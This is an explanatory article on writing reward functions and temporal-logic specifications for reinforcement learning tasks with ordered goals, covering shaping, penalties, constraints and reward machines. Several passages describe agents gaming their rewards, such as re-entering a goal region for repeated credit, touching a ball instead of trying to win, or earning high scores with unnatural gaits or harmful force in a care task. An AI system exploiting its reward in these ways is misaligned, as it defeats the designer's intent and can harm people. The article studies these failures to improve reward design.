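# Reward functions and logical specifications for tasks with several ordered goals

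## How a reward function tells an agent what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used this method to make robots walk and grasp objects. A person usually states the task by writing a reward function, a rule that sets the reward for each behaviour. The rule is often short for a single goal, but it is much harder to write when the task has several goals in a fixed order and something to avoid along the way. Some researchers therefore state such tasks in temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "always", and derive the rewards from the formula.

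### A flight with two goals and an obstacle

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) describes a quadcopter that has to fly to a place A, take a photograph there and return to its owner at B, without hitting a building O or running out of battery. Simplified, the task is to reach A, then B, and never enter O. A warehouse robot that fetches a box from the next room has a task with a similar structure.

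In the simulations, the robot is a point moving in a plane. It starts at (5, 0) and has 40 steps. In one task, it must go to A at (5, 10) and return to B at (5, 0). The building, O, is a square that runs from 4 to 6 in both directions, so it stands on the straight line between A and B.

The state is everything about the situation at one step that affects what can happen next. In this example, it consists of the robot's position and remaining fuel. An action is what the agent chooses at that step, here a velocity of at most one unit in each direction. The next state depends on the current state, the action and a small random disturbance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. Following a policy from the start produces a run, which is the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$. Because of the disturbance,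 one policy can produce many different runs. Researchers call a world like this a Markov decision process, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know these probabilities in advance and must learn by acting.

A designer also has to settle what "in A" means. Jothimurugan and colleagues do this with predicates, which are yes/no statements about a single state. Their "reach" predicate is true when the robot is less than one unit from the target in each direction, so A is a box around (5, 10) rather than a point. "Avoid O" is true whenever the robot's position lies outside the square. The designer can add any other rule that returns true or false for a state, such as "fuel is above zero", and can join predicates with "and" and "or". Bansal, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*,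 packs the same information into a labelling function, which lists for each state the predicates that hold there. Applied step by step, it turns a run into a sequence of labels. A successful flight round the right-hand side of the building might look like this at every fifth step:

| Step | Position | In A | In B | In O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 0) | no | yes | no |
| 5 | (6.5, 5) | no | no | no |
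| 10 | (5, 10) | yes | no | no |
| 15 | (6.5, 5) | no | no | no |
| 20 | (5, 0) | no | yes | no |

No single row shows that the flight succeeded, because the robot is in B both at step 0, before it has done anything, and at step 20, when it has finished. "Reach A, then B, never enter O" is built from predicates but is not itself a predicate, because it is true or false of the whole run rather than of a single step.

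### Rewards, returns and discounting

A reward function $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to each step, given the current state and action. The agent's aim is not to make any one of these numbers large but to make their sum large over the run. The usual sum, called the return, gives later rewards less weight:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 adds $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$ to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A policy can produce many runs, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over those runs weighted by how likely each one is. A policy that earns the reward after 15 steps in nine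 runs out of ten, and no reward in the tenth, has an expected return of about 0.77.

Murphy explains that discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no end (provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded) and favours policies that get to the reward sooner. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. At $\gamma = 1$ delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, which can leave the agent without guidance. In the middle of a short corridor with a reward at one end, for example, a step in the wrong direction has the same value as a step in the right one, because the agent can always turn round later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the shorter route has the higher value. The discount factor can also be read as an assumption that the interaction has a chance of $1 - \gamma$ of ending at each step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that chance is one in a hundred, so the agent in effect plans for around a hundred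 steps.

A reward is Markov when it depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also allows it to depend on the next state. A penalty of 5 for each step inside O is Markov because it depends only on the robot's position. A reward of 1 for arriving at B after a visit to A is not Markov if the state holds only position and fuel. Murphy gives another example from the video game Minecraft, where a player might give an agent the goal "shear the sheep to obtain wool". One snapshot of the game, or even two in succession, may not show whether the agent has done this. The researchers who built MineDojo, a training environment based on the game, therefore trained a model that scores the last several video frames against the text of the goal.

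Abel and colleagues give three reasons for staying with Markov rewards, even when history matters, rather than letting every reward depend on the whole history. Markov rewards are standard in the field, and they match the everyday idea of what a state of affairs is worth right now. The number of possible histories also grows so quickly with their length that a reward defined over all of them may not be a practical target for learning.

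### Defining the task and helping the agent to learn it

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward function she gives him. The reward function is how Alice conveys the task to Bob, and is separate from the task itself. The reward hypothesis is the assumption that a reward function can convey any task, in other words that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions under which this holds.

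A reward can define the task, or it can help the agent learn a task that something else defines. Abel and colleagues call the second kind of reward "bread crumbs". The quadcopter task is an example where a designer may want both. The most direct way to define this task is to give a reward of 1 for a run that reaches A and then B without entering O, and 0 for every other run. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability that the flight succeeds, so a policy that maximises the return also maximises the chance of success.

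As a teacher it is poor. Researchers call such a reward sparse: nearly every step and nearly every run earns nothing, and the agent gets no hint of which failures came close. Suppose that an untrained robot wanders into A in one run out of a hundred, and that from A it wanders back to B in one case out of a hundred. It will then see its first reward after some ten thousand runs on average, and each further goal in the sequence multiplies the wait again. (The figures are invented, but the multiplication is the real difficulty.)

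The usual remedy, reward shaping, adds rewards for partial progress. The quadcopter could be rewarded for getting closer to A, or for reaching A even if it never gets back to B. Jothimurugan and colleagues ran their learning algorithm with and without shaping to test how much it matters. The algorithm tries random changes to a policy and moves towards those that score better. Without shaping, every run that stopped short of the last goal got the same lowest score, so the algorithm had nothing to move towards unless it happened to find a policy that completed the whole sequence. Shaping mattered most for the tasks with three, four or five goals in a row. With it, success rates came close to 100 per cent in all five executions of the algorithm on each task of up to three goals, and in four out of five on the tasks with four and five. These are small experiments in a simple plane, but the same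 failure can occur in other settings.

An agent that gets partial credit may learn to collect it repeatedly and neglect the task. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The quadcopter could exploit partial credit in the same way. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each entry into A and 1 for the safe return to B. If the robot reaches A in ten steps, the fewest possible, it has thirty left. It can use those to leave and re-enter A fifteen times, for a total reward of 16 (ignoring discounting and the random disturbance), whereas a robot that takes its photograph and flies straight home collects only 2.

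Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to the form of the added payments, and found a form that avoids them. The designer first gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. The extra reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

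Let the potential be 1 inside A and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent receives an extra reward of 0.99 for entering A and $-1$ for leaving it. If it leaves on the next step, the $-1$ is discounted to $-0.99$, so the round trip adds nothing to the return. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted potential of each intermediate state is likewise added once and subtracted once, which leaves $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the designer sets the potential at the end of the run to zero, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. The return of every policy that starts from $s_0$ changes by this same amount, so the best policy under the original reward is still the best. Extra rewards of this form help the agent learn without changing the task.

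The quadcopter's reward is still not easy to write. Under the potential just described, the robot loses the credit for A as soon as it leaves, even if it already has the photograph. To let the robot keep the credit, the potential would have to depend on whether it has already been to A, which can't be determined from its position or fuel gauge. A reward for closeness to A also ignores the building, so flying straight through O earns at least as much as going round it. The designer has to add a penalty and decide how large it should be relative to the other parts of the reward.

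The designer of this flight has to decide how large the rewards for A and B should be relative to the penalty for O, given that the agent maximises only their sum. The designer also has to work out how the robot can choose between flying up to A and down to B when it is beside the building at (6.5, 5), as it is at both step 5 and step 15 of the successful run.

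## Balancing several goals in one number

When a task has several goals, designers usually give each goal its own term and add the terms together. For the quadcopter, the reward becomes

$$R(s, a) = w_A\,[\text{in A}] + w_B\,[\text{in B}] - w_O\,[\text{in O}].$$

Each bracket equals 1 when the predicate holds and 0 when it doesn't, and the designer chooses the three weights. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all three doubles every return and doesn't change how the policies rank. With $w_B = 10$ and $w_O = 5$, one arrival at B offsets two steps in O (ignoring discounting), a trade-off that the task "A, then B, never O" doesn't include.

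The designer can still look for weights under which the policy with the highest return also does the task. Which weights work, and whether any do, depends on the distances, the chance of slipping and the discount factor. Two small examples with invented figures and $\gamma = 0.95$ show how.

### Collecting the reward for A repeatedly

In the 40-step flight, a robot that kept re-entering A received a total reward of 16, while one that finished the task received 2. An obvious response is to increase the reward for reaching B. Suppose there is no step limit, each entry into A gives a reward of 1, and the robot can leave and re-enter A every two steps. B is four steps from A, and reaching B ends the run.

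A robot that has just entered A and circles from then on collects a further

$$\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^2}{1 - \gamma^2} \approx 9.26.$$

If it flies to B instead, it collects $\gamma^4 w_B \approx 0.815\,w_B$, so $w_B$ must exceed about 11.4. Below that, the best policy never goes home, even if B is worth ten times as much as A.

The threshold of 11.4 depends on the layout and the discount factor. If B is ten steps away, its reward must exceed 15.5. If B stays four steps away but the designer raises $\gamma$ to 0.99, perhaps so that the robot gives more weight to distant goals, the threshold rises to about 51. If A gives a reward for every step the robot spends inside it, staying there is worth 19, so B's reward must exceed 23 even at the original distance and discount factor.

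*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem for an agent that must visit a red cell and then a green one. Both cells need a positive reward, so the agent could sensibly stop at either. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests a way to check for such loopholes. The designer takes a run that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. In the quadcopter's case, the designer could close it by rewarding A only once, but the agent would then have to remember that it had visited A.

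### Setting the penalty for O

Suppose that the designer has solved that problem, and that the robot has collected its one reward at A. B pays 10, and each step in O costs $c$. The robot has three options. It can fly straight to B in four steps, and spend the second of them inside the building. It can take a detour of $n$ steps, with a 0.3 chance that a gust pushes it into O for one step, the sixth. Or it can wait at A for ever, which pays nothing. The expected returns are

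$$\text{straight: } 10\gamma^4 - \gamma^2 c \approx 8.15 - 0.90c$$

$$\text{detour: } 10\gamma^n - 0.3\,\gamma^6 c \approx 10\gamma^n - 0.22c$$

$$\text{waiting: } 0$$

Only the detour can satisfy the task, and it does so in seven runs out of ten. The table gives the penalties at which each option has the highest return.

| Length of detour | Straight through O | Detour | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
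| 12 steps | below 4.0 | 4.0 to 24.5 | above 24.5 |
| 30 steps | below 8.8 | 8.8 to 9.7 | above 9.7 |
| 40 steps | below 9.0 | never | above 9.0 |

Penalties of 5 and 20 both work when the detour takes 12 steps. When it takes 30, the robot goes through the building with a penalty of 5 and stays at A with a penalty of 20. A designer therefore can't assume that a penalty tuned on one map will work on another. The weights also interact. If the designer doubles the reward for B, every threshold in the table doubles.

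With a detour of 40 steps, no penalty on time in O makes the detour the best choice. Before penalties, the detour is worth 1.29 and its expected discounted time in O is 0.22 steps, which gives about 5.8 per step. The straight route is worth 8.15 for 0.90 steps, or about 9.0 per step. Waiting beats the detour at any penalty above 5.8 per step, and the straight route beats it at any penalty below 9.0, so at every penalty at least one of them is better than the detour.

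Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a short mathematical example of the same failure. The problem is to minimise $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where $\sin x$ equals $\epsilon$. If a designer replaces the limit with a penalty and minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead, no value of $c$ gives that solution. For $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and for $c$ above 1 it is at 0, which keeps $\sin x$ lower than the limit requires.

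These examples assume that the agent finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, searched for good weights using agents that had to learn their policies. The agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. The researchers gave each penalty seven possible sizes, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

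When the marker requirement was the only one, all seven agents met it, and many also did well at reaching the goal. With the lava requirement added, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. Each combination had only one training run, so some of those failures may be due to the training rather than the weights. A designer who got a bad result would also be unable to tell from it whether the weights or the training was at fault.

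### A case where no uniform penalty works

Littman and colleagues give an example where penalties fail for a different reason. An agent chooses between two actions. Action $a_1$ takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action $a_2$ takes it safely to the goal with probability $1 - p$, but with probability $p$ it enters another bad state and stays there forever. The aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That chance is zero for $a_1$ and $1 - p$ for $a_2$, so $a_2$ is better whenever $p < 1$.

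Let the goal pay 1 and let every step in a bad state cost $r$. The agent reaches the goal at the second step under either action, if it gets there at all. The expected returns are

$$G(a_1) = \gamma^2 - \gamma r$$

$$G(a_2) = (1 - p)\gamma^2 - p\,r\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = (1 - p)\gamma^2 - \frac{p\,\gamma\,r}{1 - \gamma}.$$

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by $\gamma$ shows that $a_2$ has the higher return when

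$$r\left(1 - \frac{p}{1 - \gamma}\right) > p\gamma.$$

At $\gamma = 0.8$ and $p = 0.1$, the bracket equals 0.5, so any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose correctly. At $p = 0.3$, the bracket is $-0.5$, so the left-hand side is negative for every positive $r$ and no penalty works. The inequality holds for $r$ below $-0.48$, but a negative penalty rewards the agent for being in bad states.

An agent that gets stuck receives the penalty at every later step, for a discounted total of five penalties when $\gamma = 0.8$. If the slip chance $p$ is 0.3, the careful action $a_2$ has an expected total of 1.5 penalties, compared with one for $a_1$. Raising the penalty therefore makes $a_2$ look worse. In general, a penalty can work only if $p$ is less than $1 - \gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, even a slip chance of one per cent is too high.

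The result depends on giving every bad state the same penalty. A designer with a map could penalise only the bad state on the route of $a_1$, not the one where the agent gets stuck. Any penalty above 0.24 would then produce the right choice at $p = 0.3$. But that reward is written for one particular map. Littman and colleagues want a task specification that stays the same when the environment changes, and a single penalty for all bad states does not provide one.

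### Ending the run at the first violation

The designer can fix this example by ending the run when the agent enters a bad state. An agent that takes $a_1$ then receives one penalty and never reaches the goal, so its return is $-\gamma r$. The return of $a_2$ is $(1 - p)\gamma^2 - p\gamma r$, which is higher for every $p < 1$ and $r \ge 0$.

Littman and colleagues get the same effect by having the agent remember whether it has already been in a bad state. They describe charging a penalty for the first violation only. That would not be enough if the agent could still collect the reward for the goal afterwards, since the penalty would have to exceed $p\gamma/(1-p)$, or about 0.34 at $p = 0.3$. Their logical formula goes further and counts the run as failed from the first bad state onwards, which removes the dependence on $p$. (One sentence of the paper names $a_1$ as the resulting choice, but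 the example requires $a_2$.)

Ending the run when the robot enters O also solves the problem of the 40-step detour. The straight route then never reaches B and is worth nothing, even without a penalty. The detour is worth $0.7 \times 10\gamma^n$, which is 3.78 for 12 steps, 1.50 for 30 and 0.90 for 40, so it is the best option at all three lengths. Adding a penalty can only do harm here. At 40 steps, a penalty above about 4.1 makes the robot wait again.

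The repair can fail if the reward includes a penalty for each step. Roy and colleagues note that penalties can make an agent try to end the run as soon as possible, while bonuses can make it delay the end to collect more. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 per step for fuel. The best policy is then to crash into the building deliberately, which ends the run after two steps with a return of $-1.85$. The 12-step detour has an expected return of $-3.84$, despite its chance of reaching B, and waiting forever has a return of $-19$.

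Ending the run also leaves the agent with no instructions for what to do after a violation. That may not matter in a simulation, but a real quadcopter that has clipped a building still has to land, preferably without hitting anything else.

### Limits and rankings in place of weights

Another approach is to take O out of the sum and set a limit on it. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected return $J_R$ subject to a limit $d$ on an expected cost $J_C$:

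$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Suppose the cost is the number of steps spent in O, and the limit is 0.3. If the robot must commit to one of the three options, the limit rules out the straight route, and the detour beats waiting at every length. The designer no longer needs to find a window such as 8.8 to 9.7.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a limit is also easier to check. A penalty weight sets a trade-off, and the amount of violation depends on how training turns out. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change. In their example, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method could solve the problem in one. For soft preferences, they think a penalty may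 be the better choice.

A common method for solving constrained problems still uses a penalty weight, but adjusts it during training. After each round, the algorithm updates the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is safely below it. This can be unstable. Roy and colleagues point out that if the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a requirement, the multiplier can grow so large that it disrupts learning, and they rescale the multipliers to prevent this. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer to the cosine problem at every limit they tested, but only with an update rule that included enough damping.

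The designer also has to choose the limit. Taken literally, "never enter O" means a limit of zero, which in the example leaves waiting as the only option, because the detour always carries some risk. Roy and colleagues make the choice more intuitive by stating limits as the share of time for which a behaviour may occur. This still differs from a limit on failed runs. A robot that may spend one per cent of its time in O can enter the building for one step on about one in every eight 12-step flights.

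The best policy under a constraint may also have to choose at random, which is never necessary when an agent maximises a single return. In the 40-step case, a robot could fly straight through O in three runs out of ten and give up in the other seven. Its expected time in O is then 0.3 steps, exactly the limit, and its expected return is $0.3 \times 8.15 \approx 2.44$. The detour also reaches the limit, but its expected return is only 1.29. An algorithm that allows random choices will therefore select the first policy, which never completes the task, over the detour, which completes it 70 per cent of the time. The constraint alone does not prevent this, so the designer also has to stop rewarding B after a violation.

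Designers can also rank the goals. A strict ranking has the same fault as a limit of zero, because an agent that first minimises the risk of entering O and only then considers B will never leave A. In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) avoid this by ranking safety first, then a target, then comfort (for a car, this includes smooth steering), and ending the run after a safety violation. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1. To guide learning, the method adds further rewards, multiplying the score for each requirement by the scores for all the more important ones, so that progress towards the target counts only while the car is safe.

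This method allows only one target, so "A, then B" would first have to be split into two tasks. Comfort also has less influence than its place in the ranking suggests, because the extra rewards are potential-based and leave the best policy unchanged. Two policies that are equally likely to reach the target safely are equally good under the reward, no matter how roughly one of them drives.

*Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) replaces the weighted sum with a logical combination. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner wants it to sweep or vacuum but doesn't need both, or wants the house kept 75 per cent dusted and the rest of the time spent on vacuuming. Such wishes are hard or impossible to state as weights. In the paper's language, "or" takes the higher of two scores and "and" takes the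 lower, so when two goals are joined by "and", a high score on one can't make up for a zero on the other. But the robot receives these scores at each step, and the language has no operators for time. The quadcopter is never in A and B at once, so "in A and in B" would score zero at every step of a perfect flight.

### How people choose weights in practice

Designers mostly find weights by trial and error. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined 10 of them in detail. Eight of the research teams behind those 10 described how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably.

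Knox and colleagues could estimate the returns of two runs for nine of the ten reward functions. In one run, the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine functions gave the run with the crash a higher return.

They then calculated how much risk an agent would accept under each reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this calculation with an example in which a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash $-50$. The agent is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the chance of success $p$ satisfies $10p - 50(1 - p) = 0$, which gives $p = 5/6$. It will drive even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash, although the penalty is five times the reward. For the agent to stay parked unless fewer than one trip in a million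 ends in a crash, the penalty would have to be about 10 million.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have approved of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Real-world safety is the right standard for all but one of the nine, which was for a racing game. With a much larger crash penalty, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it should not drive at all, and then it never improves. The quadcopter example showed the same problem. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent gets better.

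In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, about an hour to train an agent in a small grid. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

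In 53 per cent of cases, the final reward function failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under it did worse than it should have in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the reward functions worked, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. This is consistent with the detour example, since weights that suit a short distance can fail over a longer one.

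The most common cause was that participants (83 per cent of them) assigned rewards by ranking the four situations from best to worst, without working out what the rewards would add up to over a run. One of them gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward function was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of these noticed that the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but their own reward function still had this fault when the food and water were far apart.

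Trial and error also fits the reward to a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier dropped one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for the same task by how well agents learned from them. The rankings at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.07). These results come from one small task, and the participants had only an hour. But the task needed only four numbers, and the participants could have used a simple reward for not being hungry, which all the available algorithms could learn from.

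Feedback can help people choose weights. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw pairs of video clips, which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and the return each clip earned under their current weights. Six also saw a score, from $-1$ to 1, for how well the weights agreed with the expert's preferences overall. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts for the group with the score, and in 20 per cent for the group without it. With so few participants, the size of that difference is very uncertain. Setting the weights was laborious in both groups, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without.

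Language models now help design reward functions. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one round on a button-pressing task, the agent trained on the best of eight reward functions succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts, while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded. Most of the functions are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. The researchers think this is why extra rounds bring less and less improvement.

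High scores did not always mean good behaviour. On a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, yet two raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were authors of the study, but hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward, which supports their judgment. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

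## Why the order of goals requires memory

The quadcopter has to fly up on its first visit to (6.5, 5) and down on its second. A reward that depends only on position can't make it treat the two visits differently, whatever the weights. A much smaller task is enough to prove this.

### A corridor with three cells

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three cells, which are A, M and B from left to right. It starts in M and tries to move one cell left or right at each step, staying where it is if it runs into an end wall. The task is to reach A and then B within three steps. The only way to do this is to move left to A, right to M, and right again to B. The robot must therefore go left on its first visit to M and right on its second.

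A policy that takes one fixed action in each cell can't do this. If the robot always goes left in M, it never reaches B, and if it always goes right in M, it never reaches A. Choosing at random helps a little. Suppose the robot goes left in M with probability $x$ and always goes right in A. It succeeds if it goes left on the first visit to M and right on the second, which has probability $x(1-x)$. This is largest at $x = 1/2$, where the robot succeeds with probability $1/4$.

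If the reward is Markov and the agent maximises its discounted return, some optimal policy takes a fixed action in each state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) state the standard result behind this in *Reward Machines*. Let $q^*(s, a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that picks the action with the highest $q^*$ in every state is optimal. In the corridor, the same future rewards are available on the second visit to M as on the first. They arrive two steps later, which multiplies the value of both actions by $\gamma^2$ but doesn't change which is better. So for any Markov reward on position, some optimal policy takes one fixed action per cell, and every such policy fails the task.

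A short calculation shows that the successful run can never be strictly better than every failure. Let $V$ be the return of a robot that moves back and forth between M and A forever. Each round trip takes two steps, so the rewards from one trip are worth $(1 - \gamma^2)V$. Let $W$ be the return of a robot that goes right from the start, and from then on does whatever the successful robot does after its second visit to M. The successful robot makes one round trip to A and then collects the same rewards as this second robot, two steps later. Its return is

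$$G = (1 - \gamma^2)\,V + \gamma^2\, W.$$

This is a weighted average of $V$ and $W$, the values for two robots that fail the task, so $V$ or $W$ must be at least as large as $G$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for entering A and 10 for entering B, a robot that circles between M and A earns 5.3, and one that circles between M and B earns 52.6. A robot that does the task and then circles between M and B earns 43.6. Other rewards change these figures, but a designer can at best produce a tie, for example by setting every reward to zero.

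The calculation assumes that rewards continue after the third step. If they stopped there and the agent could see a clock, a Markov reward could produce the right run, because the clock would distinguish the two visits to M. But a clock can't reliably replace a record of where the robot has been. Suppose the robot has five steps and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. When it is back in M after two steps, it should go right if it came from A and left if it came from B, but the clock shows 2 in both cases. The quadcopter's fuel gauge has the same weakness.

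*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a similar failure in a robot that should make coffee only when someone has asked for it. If the state doesn't record requests, the robot may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often people ask and how much each cup costs to make.

### Adding one bit to the state

Now let the robot remember one bit, which is 0 until it enters A and 1 from then on. The cell M becomes two states, (M, 0) and (M, 1). A policy that goes left in (M, 0) and right in (M, 1) succeeds every time.

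The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering B when the bit is 1, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the successful run has a discounted return of $\gamma^2 = 0.81$. A robot that goes to B first needs five steps to complete the sequence and gets about 0.66, and a robot that never completes it gets 0. The position and the bit together form an augmented state. The reward depends only on the current augmented state and the action, so it is Markov, and ordinary learning algorithms can use it.

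The corridor robot lacked memory. Once it has memory, a reward of a single number per step is enough for this task.

In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues also point out that when a robot must reach one region and then another, a reward that draws it towards either region must depend on whether it has already visited the first. They add a memory state that tracks progress and give a fixed reward when the task is complete. As with the 0-or-1 reward described earlier, maximising the undiscounted return then maximises the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run completes the task. The designer doesn't have to set a weight for A or a penalty for O. The reward is sparse, so Balakrishnan and colleagues add potential-based shaping to speed up learning.

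### Working out what to remember

Researchers have extended states in this way since at least the 1990s. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out that people often want to reward something that happens over time, such as bringing coffee after a request. Adding the right information to the state by hand takes ingenuity, especially if the number of states has to stay small, so they wrote an algorithm to do it.

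The designer writes formulas about the past, using operators such as "once", "always so far" and "previously", and assigns each formula a reward that the agent receives at every step where the formula is true. For the quadcopter, the formula could be "in B now, once in A, and always outside O so far".

The algorithm splits each operator into a part about the present and a part about the previous step. "Once in A" is true now if the robot is in A now, or if "once in A" was already true one step ago. The algorithm therefore needs only one bit, updated at each step, instead of the whole history of visits to A. "Always outside O so far" needs another bit. The algorithm labels the states with these truth values, beginning at the start of the run and adding only the combinations that can occur. Bacchus and colleagues prove that the resulting problem has Markov rewards and that an optimal policy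 for it is also optimal for the original problem.

Some rewards require more memory. A reward for "the light was on $n$ steps ago" requires the agent to remember whether the light was on at each of the last $n$ steps, which gives $2^n$ possible labels. For $n = 20$, that is more than a million copies of some states. Tracking the order of A and B takes less memory because it doesn't matter how long ago the robot visited A.

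### Reward machines

A reward machine stores the memory and the rewards in one table. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea. In the 2020 version, a simple reward machine consists of five parts, $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of memory states, and $u_0$ is the one in which every run starts.
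- $F$ is a set of final states, which end the run.
- $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$ gives the next memory state, where $u$ is the current memory state and $\sigma$ is the set of predicates that are true after the robot's latest move.
- $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ gives the reward for that move.

For "A, then B, never O", the machine has two memory states and two final states. In $u_0$ the robot has not yet been to A, and in $u_1$ it has.

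| Memory state | Predicates after the move | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | in O | failed | 0 |
| $u_0$ | in A, not in O | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | not in A, not in O | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | in O | failed | 0 |
| $u_1$ | in B, not in O | done | 1 |
| $u_1$ | not in B, not in O | $u_1$ | 0 |

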